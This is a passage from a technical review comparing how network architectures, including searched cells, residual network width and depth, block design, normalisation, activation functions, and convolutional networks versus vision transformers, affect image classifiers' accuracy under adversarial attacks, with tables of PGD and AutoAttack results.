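RobNet-free beat ResNet-50 by 8.4 points on a set of house-number photographs, but by under 2 points on CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. On full ImageNet, under attacks of 4/255, RobNet-large reached 37.1% accuracy and ResNet-152 reached 36.0%, although the ResNet had more than four times as many parameters.

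### Retests with other recipes and stronger attacks

In later comparisons, RobNet's lead shrank or reversed. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) lists results for RobNet-free and DenseNet-121 after identical adversarial training. RobNet-free leads by 1.2 points under 100-step PGD (51.14% against 49.92%) and by 1.1 under AutoAttack. The original lead was 5.1 points, so most of it had already disappeared under PGD, the weaker attack.

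The training recipe can change which design is more robust. When Mok and colleagues raised the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, DenseNet-121 moved ahead of RobNet-free by 0.8 points under 20-step PGD. They also criticise RobNet's search for its narrow choice of operations.

PGD overstated the robustness of all these designs by similar amounts. Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD by 3.5 points for RobNet-free, 3.0 for DenseNet-121 and 2.6 for ResNet-18. This fits the tests by Croce and Hein, in which several adversarially trained networks scored 3 to 4 points below their published figures. PGD can overstate robustness by much more, though. In the comparison by Ou and colleagues, a design from another search, ABanditNAS, scored 50.51% under 20-step PGD, close to RobNet-free's 52.09%, but only 16.03% under AutoAttack.

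Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran the fairest retest in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They compared RobNet-large-v2 with WideResNet-28-10 and with enlarged versions of two searched designs, AdvRush and RACL. RACL's search limits how fast a network's output can change. The researchers trained all four networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over three runs.

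| Design | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 84.62% | 55.90% | 51.66% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 million | 84.57% | 52.79% | 47.48% |
| AdvRush, enlarged | 32.6 million | 84.95% | 56.99% | 52.90% |
| RACL, enlarged | 32.5 million | 83.91% | 55.98% | 51.37% |

In the original paper, RobNet-large-v2 beat WideResNet-28-10 by 3.4 points under 20-step PGD. Here it loses by 3.1, so the reversal comes mainly from the training, not from AutoAttack. The WideResNet may also have been poorly trained in the original paper. When Huang and colleagues trained it with the original adversarial loss of Mądry and colleagues, for 100 passes over the training data instead of 200, it reached 52.44% under 20-step PGD, compared with the 47.10% Guo and colleagues had measured. That difference is as large as RobNet-free's headline gain,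 even though the WideResNet's architecture was unchanged.

The same table is some of the best evidence so far that design affects robustness among accurate networks. The four designs are similar in size, were trained the same way, and have clean accuracies within about 1 point, but their accuracies under AutoAttack span 5.4 points. RobNet-large-v2 keeps 56% of its clean accuracy under attack and AdvRush keeps 62%, a wider spread than among the five designs that Wu and colleagues compared by number of dropped edges. But the four cells differ in their operations as well as their connections, so the 5.4-point span reflects the whole design.

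### Later searches and the density claim

Later searches found more robust designs without wiring them more densely. Under the standard rule for DARTS cells, each of the four nodes keeps two incoming edges with one operation each, so every cell has exactly 8 connections. After the same adversarial training, the original DARTS design scored 46.79% under AutoAttack, and ARNAS, the design that Ou and colleagues found, scored 52.66%. The number of connections can't explain differences between these designs. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) reports a DARTS-space design with 3.4 million parameters that reached 49.97%, 1.4 points above the larger RobNet-free.

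Ou and colleagues used adversarial training during their search and let cells near the output differ from cells nearer the input. In the 40 best designs from four runs, the cells near the output mostly used dilated convolutions, which read input values spaced apart, and never copied their input unchanged. This conflicts with the positive coefficients for copying in Guo and colleagues' classifier, at least for the last third of the network.

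The gain in ARNAS isn't all due to wiring. With the chosen arrangement of cells, the network had 52.36% accuracy under 20-step PGD when the last third had twice as many filters as the middle third, and 55.87% when the two had equal numbers. Keeping the numbers equal but moving the special cells from the output end to the input end lowered accuracy by a similar amount, to 52.51%. ARNAS also performs about 1.6 times as many calculations per image as RobNet-free, despite having fewer parameters, and Ou and colleagues think the extra computation affects robustness too.

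Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, trained a program to shrink large residual networks stage by stage. They report 57.66% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network of 18.8 million parameters, 10 points higher than RobNet-large-v2, which has nearly twice as many parameters. This is evidence that more capacity is not always better, but it is weak evidence about density because the program mainly removed layers and channels.

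Their figures also need checking. When they raised the limit on a PGD attack from 4/255 to 16/255, the network's accuracy fell only from 61.05% to 60.15%. One of the rival networks scored higher at 12/255 than at 8/255. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so a working attack should reduce accuracy at least as much. By contrast, the best design in Wu and colleagues' benchmark lost 21 points between 3/255 and 8/255.

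*GRAPE* (2026) starts adversarial training with a small network and gradually adds hidden units, on the view that robustness depends on how a network's capacity is organised and introduced as well as on its total size.

The benchmark of Wu and colleagues, which does not rely on shared weights, supports a weaker version of the density claim. Its best designs lost much robust accuracy only when they dropped three or four of their six edges, so a cell evidently needs enough connections to work well but gains little from more. However, dropping an edge can remove a convolution, so size varies with density in this benchmark too. Comparing the adversarially trained versions of Jung and colleagues' 408 equal-sized designs by number of dropped edges would show what density contributes when capacity is fixed.

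## Width, depth and building blocks in residual networks

Differences in capacity made it hard to tell whether dense wiring helps. Several groups have studied capacity directly by adversarially training wide residual networks that differ in how many weights they have and where in the network those weights are.

### The three stages

A wide residual network for CIFAR-10 has the same overall structure as the networks in NAS-Bench-201. Both start with one convolution, followed by three stages, an average over each channel and a final layer. In the wide residual network, each stage consists of residual blocks, which have two convolutions and a shortcut around them. Stage 1 works on the full 32 × 32 grid of positions, stage 2 on 16 × 16 and stage 3 on 8 × 8.

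Deepening a stage means adding blocks to it, and widening it means giving its convolutions more channels. The basic network has 16 channels in stage 1, 32 in stage 2 and 64 in stage 3, and a widening factor multiplies these numbers. WRN-34-10, the usual starting point, has 34 layers, with five blocks in each stage. Its widening factor is 10, so the stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels.

A 3×3 convolution between layers of c channels has 9c² weights. Each stage has twice as many channels as the one before, so each of its convolutions has four times as many weights but applies them at a quarter as many positions. The three stages therefore need about the same amount of computation, while the last one holds about three quarters of the weights.

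### Equal size, different placement

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether the last stage needs so many weights. They adversarially trained 125 versions of WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, giving each of the three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under attack varied by about 6 percentage points depending on how the blocks were divided between stages. The five most robust networks all had only 1 or 3 blocks in the last stage. The most robust had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th.

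Narrowing the last stage improved robustness as much as shortening it and removed more parameters. Cutting its widening factor from 10 to 4 raised accuracy under PGD attack from about 52% to about 54% and left the network with 17 million parameters. Removing the stage entirely lowered robust accuracy by 2 percentage points, and removing blocks from either of the first two stages also reduced robustness.

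They then scaled the narrowed design up and down. The version with twice as many channels in every stage, which they called WRN-34-R, was the most robust under PGD. They compared it with WRN-34-12, a wider version of the uniform WRN-34-10 that has about as many parameters. The accuracies below are for networks trained with TRADES. The parameter counts for each stage are calculated from the layer sizes.

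| | WRN-34-12 | WRN-34-R |
|---|---|---|
| Widening factor by stage | 12, 12, 12 | 20, 20, 8 |
| Parameters in stage 1 | 3.0 million | 8.3 million |
| Parameters in stage 2 | 12.7 million | 35.2 million |
| Parameters in stage 3 | 50.7 million | 24.5 million |
| Total parameters | 66.5 million | 68.1 million |
| Multiplications per image | 9.6 billion | 19.1 billion |
| Clean accuracy | 84.59% | 86.02% |
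| PGD, 20 steps | 56.01% | 57.66% |
| AutoAttack | 51.83% | 53.46% |

Moving capacity to earlier stages raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points. About half of that gain comes from better clean accuracy. If WRN-34-R had still classified the same share of its correctly classified clean images correctly under attack as WRN-34-12 did, it would have scored 52.7%.

Moving weights to earlier stages doubled the calculation without adding parameters, because the network uses a stage 1 weight at 1,024 positions and a stage 3 weight at only 64. Huang, Lu and colleagues, a different team, retrained both networks three times and found that the better placement gained 1.3 points with the same number of parameters. They also trained WRN-46-14, a uniform network with 128 million parameters that needs about as much calculation as WRN-34-R. It scored 52.63% under AutoAttack, 0.6 points below WRN-34-R,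 so the gain was smaller when calculation was equal.

In the original study, the gain was 0.9 points with the original adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and 0.6 with 500,000 additional training images. Narrowing the last stage also helped VGG-11 by 0.8 points and DenseNet-121 by 0.2. The published results for a DARTS network add no evidence because several match DenseNet's to the second decimal, probably through a copying error.

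These effects are small compared with the effect of when training stops. Robust accuracy on test images tends to peak and then fall during adversarial training. With the original recipe, WRN-34-12 scored 49.18% under AutoAttack at its best point in training and 46.06% at the end.

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain the benefit through the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a network's output per unit of change in its input. They estimated it by attacking the networks. Narrowing the last stage reduced it for the whole network, but narrowing stage 1 reduced it only within that stage. They suggest that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output. A low constant isn't enough for high accuracy under attack. When they shrank the narrowed design to 1 million parameters, it became very stable, but its clean accuracy fell to 80.61% and its accuracy under PGD to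 50.90%. From 4.3 million to 68.1 million parameters, accuracy under PGD rose only from 54.07% to 55.35%.

### Wider networks need a stronger penalty

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split robust accuracy into two conditions. The network must label an image correctly, and no allowed change to the image may alter that label. They measured the second condition separately as perturbation stability, the share of all images, correctly labeled or not, whose label no attack could change.

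TRADES multiplies its penalty for unstable outputs by a number, λ. Researchers had chosen λ = 6 by tuning on small networks, then used the same value for large ones. The table shows results for 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, with λ = 6 and with the best λ for each width.

| Widening factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
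| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

With the training setting λ fixed at 6, wider networks are more accurate on clean images but less stable. Doubling the widening factor from 5 to 10 seems to reduce robustness slightly, although the difference is within the variation between runs. When λ is tuned for each width, the same change raises robustness by 0.8 points. Whether width helps or hurts robustness therefore depends on λ, and an experimenter who used the same value for all widths would reach the wrong conclusion about the widest network.

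Wu, Chen and colleagues also developed a method that adjusts λ automatically during training. With it, WRN-34-10 reached 54.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 53.08% published for TRADES. But they used a different learning rate schedule, which may account for some of the gain.

The 1.65-point gain is almost exactly what Huang, Wang and colleagues got by moving capacity forward. They describe their layout as an alternative to the stronger penalty, since both reduce instability. If both correct the same fault, the gains may not be additive, and part of WRN-34-R's advantage could disappear if each network were trained with its own best λ, which neither team tested.

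### Trading width for depth

Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks. They first tried 343 ways of distributing blocks and 512 ways of distributing channels over the three stages. Robustness depended on the distribution and had little relation to total depth or total width. The best networks had half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the first two, and widening factors roughly in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1, which supports the earlier finding about the last stage.

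They then traded depth against width while holding the number of multiplications fixed. They added the number of blocks to the widening factors across all stages and calculated the share of the total that came from blocks. Robustness increased until this share reached about 0.7, then fell quickly. WRN-34-10 has 15 blocks and widening factors that sum to 30, so its share is only 0.33. By this measure, the standard wide networks are much too wide and shallow. But a block and a unit of widening factor aren't comparable, so 0.7 is a rule of thumb for this family of networks and has no meaning outside it.

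### Changing the wiring inside the block

The same team varied the wiring within each block, in a network with 11 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 16. In the table, each row after the second adds one change to the row above. All five networks have between 262 and 270 million parameters and need about 39 billion multiplications per image. CW is a 40-step attack that targets the gap between class scores.

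| Block | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: two 3×3 convolutions | 85.51% | 56.78% | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck: a 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions | 85.47% | 57.49% | 55.07% |
| Split the 3×3 convolution into parallel groups | 85.47% | 57.50% | 55.53% |
| Feed each group's output into the next group | 86.29% | 59.48% | 56.94% |
| Rescale each channel, with an added shortcut | 86.55% | 60.48% | 57.78% |

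This is one of the best-controlled tests of wiring available because size, computation and training stayed almost constant. Accuracy under attack rose by more than 3 points, while clean accuracy rose by only 1. The largest gain came from chaining the groups, which lengthens the longest path through the block. Jung and colleagues also found that stacked convolutions did better than convolutions side by side. The table lacks AutoAttack results, but the team reports that the new block alone adds about 3 points under that attack too.

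The effect of a change often depended on the rest of the network. Splitting the convolution into parallel groups reduced robustness in the basic block. Rescaling channels in the standard way improves clean accuracy in most ordinarily trained networks. Here it lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.6 points, and it helped only with the extra shortcut. The basic block did better than the bottleneck in small networks and worse in large ones.

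The RobustResNet family combines the new block with the new layout. These are the results after TRADES training, averaged over three runs, for networks that need similar amounts of computation.

| Multiplications per image | Standard network | AutoAttack | Redesigned network | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | WRN-28-10, 36.5 million parameters | 51.66% | A1, 19.2 million | 54.42% |
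| 10 billion | WRN-34-12, 66.5 million | 51.97% | A2, 39.0 million | 55.49% |
| 19 billion | WRN-46-14, 128 million | 52.63% | A3, 75.9 million | 55.84% |
| 39 billion | WRN-70-16, 267 million | 52.80% | A4, 147 million | 56.29% |

Making the standard network seven times larger added 1.1 points of accuracy under attack, while redesigning it added between 2.8 and 3.5 with about half the parameters. The redesigned networks also kept a larger share of their clean accuracy under attack, 64–65% against 61–62%. In the benchmark of Wu, Liu and colleagues, designs with very different numbers of connections all kept 60–61%, so adding edges to a small cell did not raise this share as the changes inside the block did. The reported gains from the redesign are about 3 points for the block alone, about 2.5 for the layout alone and about 3.5 for both, so they overlap.

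Huang, Lu and colleagues say that structure can affect robustness as much as the choice of adversarial training method does. Their comparisons support this only for methods that use the same data and a similar training time. The same network, WRN-28-10, scored 51.66% with their basic recipe, 57.50% in earlier work that trained it for longer with better data augmentation, and up to 62.80% in work that also used 500,000 additional images. Better training also narrowed the gap between designs. With the longer recipe and no additional images, A1 led WRN-28-10 by 1.9 points and A4 led WRN-70-16 by 1.0.

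### Scaling up

Studies of very large networks also emphasise data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) covers adversarially trained wide residual networks with 79 to 366 million parameters and fits formulas that predict the best combination of network size and number of training images for a given computing budget. All three of its fitting methods imply that the previous best network had too little training data for its size, and it mainly recommends training smaller networks on more images. The images were mostly synthetic, and one network was trained on 300 million synthetic images and no real CIFAR-10 images.

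*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces attack success by about 13 percentage points across many kinds of vision network, and that training method matters less. That average covers random changes, masks placed over the image, and corrupted or restyled pictures, but no attacks that follow the network's gradient. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the small effect of size in the table above.

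More recent work still uses wide residual networks of several sizes with synthetic data. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) gives no standard deviations for its wide residual networks because repeating adversarial training was too computationally demanding. Many effects in this section are differences of about a point between designs, which are hard to establish from single runs.

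### Batch normalisation

Most residual blocks use batch normalisation. For each channel, it subtracts the average over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations* (Coppola and Lee, 2024) summarises earlier studies that found batch normalisation improves clean accuracy but reduces robustness.

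One plausible way batch normalisation could make a network more vulnerable is by dividing each channel by its standard deviation. If a channel varies little between images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the division multiplies both its values and an attacker's change to them by 10. The learned scale can undo this, but nothing in ordinary training pushes it to do so if the channel helps to classify clean images.

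In adversarially trained networks, batch normalisation worked better overall than the alternatives. Huang, Lu and colleagues replaced it with instance normalisation, which uses the average and standard deviation of each image separately. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.43% to 49.34% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.25% to 8.18% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet also fell, from 42.09% to 17.25%, so that network had failed to learn the task properly. Group normalisation, which works on groups of channels within one image, came closer to batch normalisation and scored slightly higher under PGD on CIFAR-10 (55.82% against 55.36%). The experiment included no network without normalisation, so it doesn't show whether removing normalisation would make an adversarially trained network more robust.

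### Smooth activation functions

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. Smooth alternatives change slope gradually, such as Swish, which multiplies its input by a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input increases. The usual argument for smooth functions is that adversarial training uses gradients both to build attacks and to update weights, and a gradient that changes gradually is a better guide to what happens one step away. The attacks used in training should then be stronger, and the network should learn more from them.

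Several studies found the predicted benefit of smooth activation functions, mostly with small networks on CIFAR-10 and a single set of training settings. Huang, Lu and colleagues compared ReLU with Swish and two other smooth functions in networks of many sizes on three image sets, tuning the weight decay for each function. ReLU was better in most cases with their basic recipe of 100 passes through the data, but Swish gave a clear improvement on CIFAR-10 when they trained for 400 passes and averaged the weights over time.

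The smooth functions worked well only without weight decay on the batch normalisation scales and shifts. The team doesn't explain why, but the shapes of the functions suggest a reason. Weight decay pulls the scales towards zero, which shrinks the activation function's inputs. Halving the input of a ReLU halves its output, and the next layer can compensate. Swish is almost a straight line near zero, so shrinking its inputs makes the layer more nearly linear and removes capacity that adversarial training needs.

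### When depth hurts

Nearly all these experiments used adversarial training and residual networks, which Valentim and colleagues consider a flaw in this line of work. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) got the opposite result for depth, using ordinary training and fully connected networks that detect malicious computer traffic. They tested about 2,200 configurations, with one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 input features and three activation functions, against FGSM, PGD and a many-step version of FGSM.

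Average attack success, the share of attacked inputs that changed a correct label to a wrong one, rose steadily from one hidden layer to five for all three attacks and at every attack size. All the networks with reported clean results were at least 99.5% accurate, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the trend. But the layers ranged from 64 to 512 units, and the researchers didn't match the networks by number of parameters, so the trend can't be attributed to depth alone. More input features also made the networks easier to attack, except that going from 12 features to 30 sometimes lowered attack success. These results broadly agree with the theory of input size.

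elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that a shallow design can replace adversarial training. At an attack size of half a standard deviation per feature, a one-layer ReLU network with 30 features kept attack success below 30%, while adversarially trained networks with four and five layers and all 123 features exceeded 50%. This comparison changes the number of features along with the depth, so it can't show which of them helped.

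ReLU networks were much harder to attack than those with the other two activation functions, which the researchers attribute to gradient masking. A ReLU that is off has a gradient of zero, so the attack gets no information through it. If they are right, some of the measured robustness is only due to weak attacks, but they did not run a gradient-free attack to check. Masking probably doesn't explain the effect of depth, though, because attack success also rose with depth for the other two functions.

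Depth can make a network more vulnerable because a small change can grow at every layer. If each layer made a change 20% larger relative to the normal signal, for example, five layers would make it about 2.5 times larger. Coppola and Lee tested how a disturbance in the first layer spreads through a 20-layer residual network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They ran the network on clean images but replaced 3 of the first layer's 16 channels with the values from attacked images. Replacing the three most vulnerable channels cut accuracy by 98%, as the later layers turned the disturbance into wrong labels, while most other sets of three had little effect.

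Adversarial training teaches the weights to limit how much an input change grows through the layers, because the loss rises whenever the change grows enough to affect the label. Ordinary training doesn't directly penalise this growth. With adversarial training, additional layers mostly add capacity, which helps on a task where WRN-34-R still misclassifies 14% of clean images after TRADES training. In the traffic detectors, one hidden layer already classified more than 99.5% of clean traffic correctly, so further layers could add almost nothing except room for the change to grow.

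However, greater depth doesn't always reduce robustness under ordinary training. Among the ordinarily trained designs of Jung and colleagues, those with more convolutions in a row were more robust. *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise* (Cheng and Hu, 2020) found that deeper convolutional networks usually handled altered images better, though the gains shrank as depth increased and the alterations weren't aimed at any particular network. Even with adversarial training, adding blocks to the last stage of the residual networks reduced robustness, and so did giving up too much width for depth.

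## Convolutional networks and transformers under matched training

Nearly all the image classifiers compared so far are convolutional. Vision transformers connect the parts of an image differently, so the two families differ in wiring far more than two convolutional networks whose residual blocks are arranged differently.

A 3×3 convolution computes each new value from one position and its eight neighbours, using the same weights at every position and for every image. A convolutional network can combine information from distant parts of the image only after many layers or after shrinking the image. A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. In each block that follows, an attention layer scores how relevant every patch is to every other, converts the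 scores into shares that add up to 1, and replaces each patch's numbers with a mixture of all the patches' numbers in those proportions. So each patch can draw on the whole image from the first block, and the strength of each connection depends on the image.

Attention lets a transformer use evidence from the whole image, but it also lets a change in one patch affect every other patch in a single layer. So it isn't obvious from this difference whether transformers or convolutional networks are more robust to attack.

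Early comparisons favoured transformers. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) describe one team that found convolutions harmful to adversarial robustness, and another that found transformers better at handling damaged or unusual images after pre-training on very large datasets. Bai, Mei and colleagues considered these comparisons unfair because they typically matched a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters against a ViT-B with about 86 million. The networks also differed in training data, training length and augmentation (random alterations to the training images).

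### What remained after matching

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. After 100 epochs of ordinary training on ImageNet, their clean accuracies were 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with ε = 0.001 of the pixel range, about a quarter of one colour step, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. At ε = 4/255, both fell to 0%. Bai and colleagues trained each network with the optimiser and augmentation usual for its family, so the 4-point gap could come from the training as easily as from the topology.

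They then trained both networks against one-step attacks of 4/255. With its usual strong augmentation, DeiT-S failed to learn and had only about 4% accuracy under 5-step PGD. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised its accuracy to about 44%. The final results also include a ResNet-50 that uses GELU, the smooth activation function normally used in transformers, instead of ReLU.

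| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S (GELU) | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The transformer's 9-point lead under AutoAttack disappeared when the ResNet got the same activation function, GELU. An activation function is part of a network's structure, although Bai and colleagues count GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe. The result is therefore good evidence that attention didn't cause the gap, but not that structure is unimportant.

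The gain is surprisingly large, given that Huang, Lu and colleagues found ReLU better than smooth functions in most of their tests with a basic training recipe. One possible reason is that Bai and colleagues trained with a one-step attack, and smooth functions help more with that kind of training than with training that uses an attack that recomputes the gradient.

The two recipes were still not identical. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and was unstable with the transformer's strong augmentation. With the older ResNet recipe, DeiT-S scored only 59.9% on clean images and 31.9% under 100-step PGD, about the same PGD accuracy as the ReLU ResNet. The families also tied when each had settings that suited it. Giving suitable settings to only one family would have made it look clearly more robust.

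Training explained an even larger gap under a different kind of attack, which pastes four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. After ordinary training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. When Bai and colleagues retrained the ResNet with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, its accuracy under attack rose to 49.1%. Adding random distortions raised it to 52.4%.

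Transformers did stay ahead on damaged and unusual images, and Bai and colleagues credited attention for that. Later work disputes this too. Wang, Bai and colleagues (*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, 2022) matched transformers on such images with purely convolutional networks by cutting the input into patches, enlarging the filters, and using fewer activation and normalisation layers. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, 2022) compared transformers with ConvNeXt, a modernised ResNet, and found no clear winner. Neither result concerns deliberate attacks, so they are evidence about the benefits of attention more than about adversarial robustness.

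### Modern designs on ImageNet

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained three designs adversarially at 4/255. ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million parameters and reduces the image's resolution in stages. ViT-S has 22.1 million parameters and keeps the same grid of patches throughout. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the ViT's patches and constant grid but uses convolutions in place of attention. All three need similar amounts of computation.

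The team also replaced each network's first layer. A ViT normally converts each 16×16 patch into a vector in a single step. The replacement uses four convolutions in sequence, each halving the resolution. ConvNeXt starts from 4×4 patches, so it needs only two.

Each row of the table adds one change to the training used in the row above. Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack, first with the usual patch layer and then with the small convolutions.

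| Training | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, light augmentation, 50 passes | 37.1% / 37.6% | 31.7% / 33.5% | 31.8% / 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6% / 42.2% | 38.9% / 41.8% | 39.1% / 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% / 47.5% | 38.5% / 42.1% | 39.2% / 44.0% |
| 300 passes | 48.6% / 49.5% | 44.2% / 45.9% | 44.0% / 48.1% |

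The comparison between the isotropic ConvNeXt and the ViT comes closest to isolating the effect of attention. With the patch layer, the two differ by at most 0.7 points under each shared recipe. With small convolutions at the start, the ViT leads by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Attention may therefore help a little in some settings, but its effect is far smaller than that of the training recipe, which added between 11 and 14 points to every design.

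Which family does better also depends on the training recipe. Among the networks with a convolutional first layer, the ViT is 2.1 points ahead of ConvNeXt-T in the second row and 3.5 behind in the third, because heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt immediately but helped the ViT only with longer training. After 300 passes the gap is 1.4 points, and ConvNeXt-T is the larger network.

Results from different teams are even harder to compare. Singh and colleagues list four adversarially trained versions of the same ViT-S, with AutoAttack scores from 36.56% to 44.04%. This range is wider than most of the gaps between architecture families.

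Robustness also depends on the size of the test images. All these networks trained on 224-pixel images, but they were most robust on images of 256 or 288 pixels, gaining 0.2 to 2.2 points depending on the design. Larger images had made the ordinarily trained networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues more vulnerable, but here the extra detail outweighed that effect at 4/255. At 8/255 the extra detail did not outweigh it for the larger ConvNeXt-B, whose accuracy fell from 30.4% at 224 pixels to 27.9% at 320.

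### Replacing the first layer

The first row of the table best isolates the effect of the new first layer, because both versions of each network start from random weights and train identically. The small convolutions added 2.6 points to the ViT, 1.8 to the isotropic ConvNeXt and 0.5 to ConvNeXt-T, while adding at most 0.7 million parameters.

The effect was much larger for attacks not used in training. Singh and colleagues trained only against changes limited per colour value, then tested with ones limited by their L2 norm. In the same first row, accuracy under an L2 attack of size 2 rose from 28.9% to 40.2% for ConvNeXt-T and from 20.8% to 40.0% for the isotropic version. After the full recipe, the new layer raised this accuracy by 10 to 13 points in all three designs.

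This is one of the largest effects of wiring in any controlled comparison, and it comes from how the network reduces the resolution of its input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found a difference there when they replaced strided convolutions with average pooling. NAS-Bench-201 keeps that part of the network fixed. Singh and colleagues don't know why the small convolutions help so much against unfamiliar attacks. The result also goes against the advice of Wang, Bai and colleagues, who made networks more robust to natural changes by cutting the input into patches.

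The benefit shrinks in larger networks. In ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million parameters, the new layer left accuracy under the attack used in training at 54.4% and added only 1.5 points under the L2 attack. ViT-B still gained 2.6 points under the attack used in training.

Singh and colleagues conclude that neither family is clearly better. With the new first layer and 250 passes, ConvNeXt-B scored 56.1% against the attack used in training and ViT-B scored 54.7%. Under the L2 attack, the ViT led by 56.3% to 49.1%, so the better choice depends on which attack a designer expects.

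### The public rankings

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. Convolutional networks lead its CIFAR rankings, and transformers lead its ImageNet rankings. The CIFAR standings below are from April 2026. The ImageNet standings are from about March 2025 and come from a copy of the project's model list on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software.

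| Images and attack size | Leading model | Best model of the other family |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 73.71% | XCiT-L12, 57.58% (44th) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, 42.66% | XCiT-L12, 35.08% (9th) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, 59.68% | ConvNeXt-L, 58.48% (5th) |

On CIFAR-10, data accounts for most of the convolutional lead. The leading network trained on 300 million synthetic images. WideResNet-70-16, which appears in the ranking several times with different training data, scores 57.14% with no additional images, 64.20% with 1 million synthetic images and 70.69% with 50 million. Other parts of the training recipe also changed between these entries, but the gain of more than 13 points for a fixed design is far larger than any gap between matched families. Size matters less, since a network half as wide as the leader and slightly shallower, also trained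 on 300 million synthetic images, scores 71.59%, or 2.1 points lower.

XCiT-L12, the best transformer in both CIFAR rankings, was adapted from a network already robust on ImageNet, without such a supply of synthetic images. Singh and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt-B in the same way and got 58.17% on CIFAR-10, against XCiT's 57.58%. XCiT scores slightly higher in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, with 35.08% against 34.24% for their ConvNeXt-B on the same images. The two networks score similarly when trained on similar data, and a transformer trained on 50 million synthetic images might well rank much higher.

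The best comparison on ImageNet is between two networks from one team, Swin-L (59.56% accuracy under attack, in second place) and ConvNeXt-L (58.48%). Swin-L keeps about 75.5% of its clean accuracy under attack and ConvNeXt-L about 75.0%, so most of Swin-L's 1.1-point lead comes from better clean accuracy. The team's smaller versions, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, which are almost equal in size and were trained for 300 passes over the data, scored 56.16% and 55.82% under attack.

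Swin and ConvNeXt are also the most similar designs from the two families. Swin computes attention within small windows of neighbouring patches and merges patches in stages, so its connections are more local than a ViT's. ConvNeXt borrowed several features from Swin. The near tie between them is therefore weak evidence about how attention that spans the whole image affects robustness.

Going from the base to the large version adds 3.4 points for Swin and 2.7 for ConvNeXt. Both gains exceed the difference between the families at either size. With the convolutional first layer, training for 250 passes instead of 50 added 1.8 points for ConvNeXt-B and 2.1 for ViT-B. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also attributes recent progress to scale, saying that the CIFAR-10 records are due to 50 million added images and the strong ImageNet results to larger models.

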